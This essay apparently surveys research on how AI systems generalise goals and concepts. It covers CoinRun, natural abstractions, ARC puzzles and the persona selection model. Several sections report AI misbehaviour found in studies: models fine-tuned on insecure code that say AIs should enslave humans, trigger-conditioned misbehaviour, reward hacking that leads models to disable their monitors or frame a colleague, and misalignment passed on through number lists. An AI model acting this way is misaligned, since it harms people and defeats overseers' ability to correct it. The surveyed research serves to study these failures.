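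An agent with separate values for red, crosses and diamonds may go to the red cross throughout training without having "red cross" as a single goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term "misgeneralization" obscures such cases. He imagines two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in cells and drugs them with opiates. The other never cared about happiness. Its other goals, such as basic desires for energy and memory, happened to produce kind behaviour in training but no longer do when conditions change.

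Soares finds "misgeneralisation" misleading for both systems, but especially for the one with mixed goals, because it had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. He compares that system to primates. Natural selection favoured those that left more descendants, but the primates that invented condoms had never been pursuing reproductive fitness, so they were not misapplying a concept of it.

Soares thinks the distinction matters because the two systems need different remedies. Designers would have to give one a better concept of happiness, and find out how to make the other pursue any one concept at all. He also worries that people will see misgeneralisation as a lack of skill that smarter systems will overcome, although a system can understand what people mean without pursuing it.

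Defenders of the term "goal misgeneralisation" reply that it describes a system's behaviour, not its internal workings. In training, "gets the coin" and "goes right" both describe what the CoinRun agent does, and afterwards only "goes right" does. On this view, "mis" means that the behaviour departs from what the designers intended, as when a programmer complains that her software did the wrong thing. Critics answer that the word still suggests a natural, correct way to extend the examples, and one proposed "malgeneralisation" instead.

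Another reply is that the system with the opiates may not be a case of goal misgeneralisation. If it was rewarded for making people happy, and drugged people count as happy by that measure, it still earns a high reward, so under Langosco and colleagues' definition the fault would lie in the reward. Some also doubt that having one wrong goal differs sharply from having a mixture of goals, since in both cases the system has failed to acquire the right one.

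The behavioural definition is useful for experiments because researchers can apply it without knowing what goal a network represents, if any. But Soares's point seems to apply to CoinRun. The critic's estimates hardly depended on the coin, so there is little evidence that the agent ever had the intended goal and then extended it badly. The maze agents are less clear, because they did value features of their goals.

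### From mazes to language models

All the game-playing agents lacked the background understanding that people bring to a game. A person who had only ever found the coin at the end of a level would probably still go for it when it moved, because people know that coins in games are meant to be collected. A language model has been trained on text about coins and games, and its users can tell it what they want. This is a good reason to doubt that CoinRun shows how often such models will pursue the wrong goal. Gopher had both advantages and still produced the question "What's 6?", but it is an old model and the mistake was small.

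Methods developed on toy agents can work on larger systems. According to *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, research on the mouse and the cheese led researchers to discover that language models can be controlled with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs.

Goal misgeneralisation is much harder to identify in a language model than in a game. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although its training was meant to make it harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, and then extended this to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. Because the reward may therefore have been at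 fault, Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation.

The designers of CoinRun also knew which feature of the training levels never varied. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants once she would rather meet by video. Few designers would have thought to list "there is no pandemic" among the features of their training data. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what share of such fixed features cause goal misgeneralisation when they change. That would be better evidence than more examples chosen to show the failure.

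Brown and Young hope to understand how several stages of training shape the values of the most advanced AI systems. So far they have tested one type of network with one training method, and trained each agent only once. Their two stages were equally long and each had a definite goal, whereas pretraining on text does not reward pursuing any one goal in the world. They also knew all ten colours and shapes that could matter, and nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model. If early values persist in language models, their persistence could be helpful or harmful, depending on what the models learned from human text before anyone began to reward them.

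## Do people and machines arrive at the same concepts?

If every capable learner eventually acquired the concept of a boat, the photographs would only have to show which of the learner's existing concepts the designers meant. Some researchers expect roughly this to happen, because they think the structure of the world determines which concepts are worth having. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls his version the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's view that what we see is a shadow of an underlying reality.

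### Information that stays relevant at a distance

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. This changes many voltages inside the processor, but anyone who wants to predict what will appear on the screen can ignore almost all of them. More than a few microns from the circuit that does the sum, all that matters is that the machine is adding 4 and 3.

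The argument can be made general. Let X be the exact state of some object, and let Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and so on be the states of successive layers of its surroundings, where X affects each layer only through the one before. The mutual information I(X; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about X, then cannot grow from one layer to the next:

I(X; Y₁) ≥ I(X; Y₂) ≥ I(X; Y₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information about the object can only fall from layer to layer, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Far from the object, each layer therefore passes on almost all the information that reaches it. Wentworth calls this the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem does not determine how much information gets that far. Wentworth makes the empirical claim that a short summary can usually capture it, and argues that otherwise science could not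 work as it does.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses a gear to show why different learners might find the same summary. Each chunk of metal in the gear turns with the whole and also rattles a little. To someone who knows the rotation, the rattling of one chunk gives no information about a distant chunk. Suppose each chunk indicates the rotation with a typical error of 3 degrees. A learner who averages 100 chunks will usually be within about 0.3 degrees (3/√100) of the true rotation. So will a learner who averages 100 different chunks, and the two will nearly agree despite sharing no observations.

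Wentworth's full hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that such summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners will find approximately the same ones. For example, an observer across the harbour can ignore the arrangement of a boat's molecules but needs to track its size and heading, whether by radar or by camera.

If this is right, a capable learner will probably have concepts of both boats and water. But, as with natural kinds, the hypothesis doesn't predict which of the two a set of labelled photographs will teach it to detect. The evidence was also thin for a long time. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the idea, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough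 version and was still working out the details.

### Measuring whether networks converge

There is much more data on the platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), Huh and colleagues proposed that representations become more similar as networks grow, even when one network handles images and the other handles text. This would suggest that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

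Researchers cannot directly compare the lists of numbers that two networks use to represent inputs, because the lists may differ in length and their numbers stand for different things. Instead, researchers often compare which inputs each network treats as similar. In one such test, an image network processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others with the closest representations in the image network, and do the same for its caption in the language model. If the two sets of ten have two members in common, the photograph scores 0.2. The average over all the photographs is the networks' mutual nearest-neighbour score, which would be about 0.01 for two unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had higher scores with image networks. The highest score was only about 0.16, and they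 left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes another method, model stitching, as a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still works.

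Gröger and colleagues showed that the size of a model can inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs, while two 80-layer networks offer 6,400, so larger networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by using scores from shuffled inputs, where any match is accidental, as a baseline. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the rise in similarity with model size then largely disappeared for overall measures but remained for nearest neighbours. The distances between neighbours did not match in the same way. Larger networks are therefore more alike in which things they place closest to a dinghy, for example, but apparently not in how close they place them.

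Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. They consider it an open question whether networks converge in that wider sense.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a loose enough standard can make convergence almost trivial. Suppose each network describes each of 1,000 photographs with 4,096 numbers. A linear formula for converting one network's numbers into the other's then has so many adjustable weights that, for almost any pair of networks, some choice of weights makes the conversion exact.

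Architecture explains some of the similarity too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, and trained models scored 0.612. The trained models were most similar early in processing the input and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, so the comparison should be repeated with a measure based on nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging to.

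These networks may be converging on human concepts, because nearly all of them learned from photographs that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write. This is a serious objection to treating their similarity as evidence about the structure of the world. It matters less to a harbour office, which only needs the model to sort boats as people do. The office would still have reason to worry about objects that people have rarely photographed or written about.

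### Teaching networks human similarity

Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to bring image networks closer to human judgements. Using a public dataset in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures, they adjusted an existing image model until its choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled people's. They then used this model to judge a much larger set of images and trained other networks to match its judgements.

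Afterwards the networks agreed more with people on new odd-one-out questions, for both fine distinctions and broad ones, such as animals versus vehicles. They also learned new categories better from a few examples and coped better with some distribution shifts. Human judgements of similarity therefore contained information that helped the networks generalise and that ordinary training had not provided. However, the networks learned a pooled judgement, which leaves out the differences between people that Marti and colleagues found.

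### Are values natural abstractions?

Wentworth's argument seems to cover many social concepts. A debt leaves traces in a contract, in two sets of accounts, and in how the borrower and the lender behave, so information about it is redundant, much like information about a gear's rotation. A learner that had to predict people's behaviour would do badly without the concept of debt. Any convergence on that concept is limited to learners that study people, since one that studied only rocks and stars would have no use for it.

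The argument partly extends to values. If a harbour master hates cruelty to animals, that hatred affects what he does in many situations, and anyone who wants to predict his behaviour needs some summary of it. A learner can have that summary without hating cruelty.

However, a summary that is good enough for prediction may be too rough to act on. Whether a learner tracks contentment or smiles makes little difference to most predictions, but it matters a great deal in Yudkowsky's case of a machine that can force people to smile. People have never faced such cases, so their behaviour offers little evidence of what they would think of them. If McDowell is right that the things people call cruel share nothing an outsider could see, there may also be no short summary of cruelty for a learner that has not first understood why people care about it.

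Most of the convergence tests above used photographs and captions, so they are weak evidence about values. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) is more relevant. It repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts. The models' answers correlated well with each other but very poorly with people's. Their answers included internal states, such as feelings, less often than people's did, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. In another experiment, the models rated concepts instead of listing their properties, and did reasonably well. They may therefore represent the fact that a concept involves feelings without mentioning it unprompted. Even so, a tendency to leave out how people feel would be a bad sign for concepts such as cruelty.

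### 480 puzzles and the rules behind the answers

It is hard to tell from a correct answer whether a person and a machine used the same concept. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models to state their rules as well as their answers. They used puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based ARC on ideas about objects, number and space that he took to be close to innate in people.

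ConceptARC, by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, is a simpler collection that covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 puzzles. Beger and colleagues gave these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In one version the models saw pictures of the grids, and in the other they read text with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from Moskvichev's study, in which people had seen the puzzles as pictures and explained their correct answers.

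The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. One person's rule was to select the middle colour, and o3 gave essentially the same rule. Claude's rule was to find the colour codes that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it relied on the numerical order of the codes, which has no meaning.

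With text input, o3 got 77.1 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people. It scored 75.6 per cent when it could also write and run Python programs. The researchers used this second setting to compare the three models' rules. The last four columns of the table show shares of the correct grids only.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
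|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, pictures | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The human figure rises to 8.9 per cent if we exclude the rules that nobody could classify. Over all 480 puzzles, o3 gave a correct grid with an intended rule in 55 per cent of cases. People did so in between 54 and 68 per cent, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended.

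Models could also state the right rule and still get the grid wrong. The following shares of all puzzles include rules given with both correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Correct grid, text | Intended rule, text | Correct grid, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

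With text, o3's accuracy was about 20 points higher than Claude's, yet both found the intended rule equally often. With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, so accuracy understated their grasp of the rules. A single wrong cell makes a grid incorrect, and the models often misjudged a grid's size, misplaced an object slightly or confused colours. These perceptual errors occurred in 49 per cent of o3's picture puzzles and 77 per cent of Gemini's.

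The stated rules matched the grids in over 90 per cent of cases, which is encouraging but does not prove that the models used those rules to solve the puzzles. The sorting also required judgement, although four annotators working independently on a sample agreed 85 per cent of the time on average. A bigger weakness in the comparison with people is that they saw colours while the models read numbers, which lend themselves to rules about size and order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they solved the puzzles from numbers.

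The researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". Its accuracy on public puzzles from the original ARC fell from 77 and 81 per cent in two runs with digits to 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. Unusual symbols may also be harder for a language model to read, but they don't change a puzzle's rule, and a person could soon get used to them.

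### Newer models

The three models in the main study date from 2025, and scores on ARC have risen steeply since. The ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 98 per cent on the original benchmark for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether such scores reflect a usable grasp of the rules. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models 400 public ARC tasks. For each task, a model had to do five things besides solving the puzzle:

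- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The three best-known models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the original puzzles. The five models handled all five other uses correctly on only 21 to 58 per cent of tasks. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that got each use right 85 per cent of the time, independently, would get all five right only 44 per cent of the time. But the models also often contradicted rules they had stated correctly, which is harder to explain away. On 50 new tasks that no model could have trained on, they got all five uses right only 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

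No comparable figures exist for people. The researchers kept a new task if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve the ordinary puzzle, but they did not ask those colleagues to do the other five things. Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort. The results show that near-perfect ARC scores overstate how flexibly these models can use a rule, but they do not measure how far the models fall short of people.

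Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks for the 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It scored 83 per cent on "centre" and 33 per cent on "count". Even the best model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24 per cent of tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped tasks by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, much more than by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". A human annotator who had the list of 16 concepts matched 97 per cent of the tasks to the intended one. This shows that people can recognise the designers' grouping, but it doesn't show that they would choose it themselves. Recolouring and removing are human concepts too, and a person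 asked to sort the tasks freely might well use them.

### Do machines misunderstand in the same way?

Teachers assume that a pupil who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly has understood the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference works only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They define an interpretation of a concept as a way of classifying every possible example as valid or not. A set of questions is a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way could answer all of them correctly. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, so it could pass the keystone questions and still have the wrong interpretation. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

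"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. The potemkin rate is a measure of how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

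The first of these figures is a doubled error rate. Guessing would be right half the time in the recognition task, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 equal to chance. The models were wrong in about 28 per cent of cases. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, an online critique, objects to the doubling. (It also halves the other two figures, although the paper describes doubling only for recognition.) Its better objection is that the study did not test people. Students often memorise a definition that they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not show that a person understands the concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues examined individual failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them, but that is no substitute for a human score.

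Their test of coherence depends less on a comparison with people. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it to classify its own answer. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in under 2 per cent. This inconsistency may therefore be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against treating understanding as all-or-nothing, so that one striking failure would prove a system lacks it.

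In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on how people and machines go wrong. They collected 6,261 different wrong answers that people had given to ARC puzzles and 4,166 from reasoning models. For each one, they gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had it change a few lines. They kept only altered programs that produced exactly the same wrong answer, and found them for about half of the human errors and about half of the machine errors.

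Each altered program is a guess at the rule behind a mistake. Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple, fitted only some of the examples, or depended on the wrong feature. In the human data, 1.7 per cent of the errors that the method could reproduce came from rules that fitted every example and still gave the "wrong" answer. These people had done nothing illogical, but had chosen a different rule from the one the designer meant. The models simplified less when they reasoned for longer.

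This counts against the idea that machine misunderstandings are completely unlike human ones, at least for these puzzles. But it concerns kinds of error, and two solvers can both oversimplify without arriving at the same rule. The method also started from correct programs and allowed only a few changes, so stranger mistakes would mostly be in the half it could not reproduce.

Background knowledge can even produce mistakes that look human. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would judge altered technical definitions to be correct. One definition described a standby element that takes over when a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version left out the quoted words. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted it when they reasoned before answering, apparently because they knew the intended meaning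 and filled the gap, and an engineer reading quickly might well have done the same. In 78 cases, both models accepted a false definition that at least one model rejected without reasoning first.

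## How does pretraining shape what a model makes of its later training?

The background knowledge that lets a language model fill a gap in a definition may also affect what it learns from new examples. By the time developers fine-tune the model, it has learned to predict an enormous amount of text by and about people.

The harbour office planned to train a model on the records of hurried clerks, who never entered boats on trailers. A network that started from random numbers could learn little from these records except which boats to leave out. A pretrained model might also learn something about the clerks, because a model that predicts text well will have learned that people who leave boats out of a register are often careless about other things. Training on the records might therefore lead it to make mistakes in dates and fees too, even if every date and fee in the records was right.

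Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic, turn this idea into a general account of AI assistants. They argue that a model cannot predict novels and forum discussions well without modelling the people in them, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's side of conversations with users. They say that others had already proposed most of this.

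On this account, the way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. As a formula,

P(persona | prompt, response) ∝ P(response | prompt, persona) · P(persona).

This is Bayes' rule again, with personas in place of the possible meanings of a new word. Pretraining supplies both the prior (how common each persona is) and the likelihood (how each would respond).

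### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Much of the interest in this account comes from a result that surprised the people who found it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. The requests did not mention security, and every response was code with a security flaw and no accompanying comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new tasks.

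The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed on subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. They selected the eight questions and used another model to score the answers, so the figures don't show how often such a model would do harm in ordinary use.

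Their control experiments are more informative than the rates. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become harmful in the same general way, whereas the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests. Another control kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it, for example for teaching. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what it implied about its author's intentions.

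Post-training teaches a model to tell good assistants from bad ones, but a model can become misaligned in this way without it. Betley and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. The model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a programming task. It then gave harmful answers even more often than the post-trained version. They advise caution about this comparison because some answers were hard to classify, such as a line of code that made a web page display "join my cult".

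### What the code implies about its author

A small calculation shows how insecure code could change a persona. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the Assistant is malicious with probability 0.01 and careful with probability 0.99. A malicious programmer inserts a security flaw half the time, and a careful one makes such a mistake once in 200 programs. After one insecure program, the probability of malice is

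(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50.

If the prompt asks for insecure code, and both personas would comply equally often, the program is no evidence for either.

| Persona | Before any example | After one insecure program | After two | After one that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Careful | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Some critics object that the account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained or in a hurry, so if the model had stayed harmless, the account's defenders could have said that the model had become a bad programmer. Adding a third persona to the calculation shows that this objection holds after one insecure program but weakens after several. If the Assistant is malicious with probability 0.01, careless with probability 0.20 and careful otherwise,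 and a careless programmer leaves a flaw in one program out of ten, then after one insecure program the probability of carelessness is 69 per cent and that of malice is 17 per cent. After three in a row, the probability of malice is 86 per cent. Careless people sometimes write secure code, so 6,000 flawed programs in a row look deliberate. Defenders add that many of the flaws are blatant, such as a command that gives every user full access to a file.

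By this calculation, the probability of malice would be practically 1 after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers only about a fifth of the time. A malicious character need not give a harmful answer every time, which may explain part of the gap. The model may also have partly learned a narrower rule, such as "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before". That rule fits the examples equally well, but *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as literally conditioning on evidence.

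A model's behaviour also depends on the context of the question. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models gave harmful answers more often when they had to answer in the form of a Python program, as in training. They also made models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a certain trigger. Marks and colleagues allow for this, because they think post-training produces a range of possible Assistants and the conversation selects among them.

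### Old birds, number lists and rewards

Harmless examples can also change a persona. In 2025, Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. This is easier to explain than the effect of the insecure code, since somebody who uses such names without comment probably does come from that period. A person who read the same examples might well guess the century, but would be very unlikely to conclude that they should ignore everything that has happened since.

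The effect can also start from rewards. Models in training sometimes reward hack, meaning they find a way to score well without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that in the kind of training used for commercial models, reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour. They tested, for example, whether a model would disable the systems that monitor it, or frame a human colleague to gain more control over a company's resources. This matters more in practice than the insecure code, because a model that discovers cheating and is rewarded for it produces the bad examples itself, without anyone having to assemble them.

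In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the lists, leaving out the instruction. The lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which might also have made a human reader suspicious of whoever wrote them. The fine-tuned copy gave some harmful answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data. Copies fine-tuned on lists from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost none.

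*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a version in which the training data were numbers generated by a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers discarded every answer that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. The filter may have missed some associations, but nobody reading such a list would recognise a villain. The student model evidently picked up information about its teacher in a way that has little to do with what the numbers mean to people.

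### Changing what an example implies

If bad examples do harm because of what they imply about the Assistant, developers could keep the examples but change what they imply. In a method called inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

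Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example in three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. With all three, the models became much less broadly misaligned than models trained without the sentence, but they still learned the narrow habit and showed it even when the sentence was absent. If the instruction had fully explained the examples, as in the last column of the table above, the models should have learned nothing. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction accounts for the malice but not the particular habit. This makes sense, because an evil assistant could do harm in many ways, and the instruction doesn't explain why it always chose the same one.

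Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, report several limits of the method. Developers have to know about the bad behaviour in advance to write an instruction that asks for it. Longer training may weaken the protection. One model they inoculated while training it on examples of reward hacking also cheated more than an uninoculated model when explicitly told to. Even so, developers already use inoculation prompting on leading commercial models, according to Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*.

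The protection also depends on wording in ways that a school play does not. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence. The copies still gave misaligned answers under some other instructions, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". A person would hardly treat a request for honesty as permission to be evil, but the two sentences have the same form, and in this training the models had seen that form only before bad behaviour.

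*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activity just before it answers under different instructions. The closer this activity was to the activity under the training instruction, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned. This similarity predicted the strength of the effect better than similarity between the texts of the instructions did.

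In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to confine bad behaviour to prompts that contained a made-up word for a quarantined setting. Replacing the word with English synonyms often still produced the behaviour, which suggests that the word's meaning played some part. But negating the prompt also produced the behaviour, whereas a person told that they were not in quarantine would have concluded that the behaviour did not apply. The strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

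### Evidence from inside the models

Marks and colleagues also cite research on what networks represent internally. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. The pattern was also active when the model processed pretraining text with "quotes from morally questionable characters". So fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a kind of character that the model could already represent. Lu and colleagues found something similar for the Assistant. They found that its representation lies close to those of helpful professionals, and that the dimension associated with it already exists in models that have only been pretrained.

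This is good evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned from text, but Marks and colleagues mention a possible bias. If researchers can recognise reused representations more easily than new ones, they will overestimate how common reuse is. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found a few representations specific to post-trained models, less than 1 per cent in one case. Some of these concern refusals and false information.

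Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that fits no plausible character, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's rejection of correct sums. In one case, Haiku rejected a sum it had already confirmed in its reasoning, then immediately apologised. They compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions who is trying to play a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but an account that explains every strange mistake as a bad performance becomes hard to refute. *Chunky Post-Training* attributes such failures to accidental patterns in the training data, rather than to a character.

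The largest question they leave open is whether a model has any aims beyond those of the characters it plays. At one extreme, the model is an agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. At the other, it is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all the aims are the Assistant's.

One of their experiments rules out the simplest version of the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin toss would decide Claude's task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over many such messages, the model it was built from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant was not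 speaking. The model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

They also expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, although they had not noticed this during 2025. Networks can learn to play chess at a superhuman level from rewards alone, so training on rewards can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any persona.

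### Do traits spread as they do in people?

The account should predict results as well as explain them afterwards. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, using 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They studied Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured how much the others changed, which they call spillover. Depending on the model, they used up to four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and training on a reward for showing the trait. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

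They then compared several ways of forecasting the spillover from fine-tuning on example answers. In the table, a forecast scores 1 if it ranks all the changes correctly and 0 if it is useless.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
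| Training the same model on a reward for the trait | 0.42 |
| The best predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

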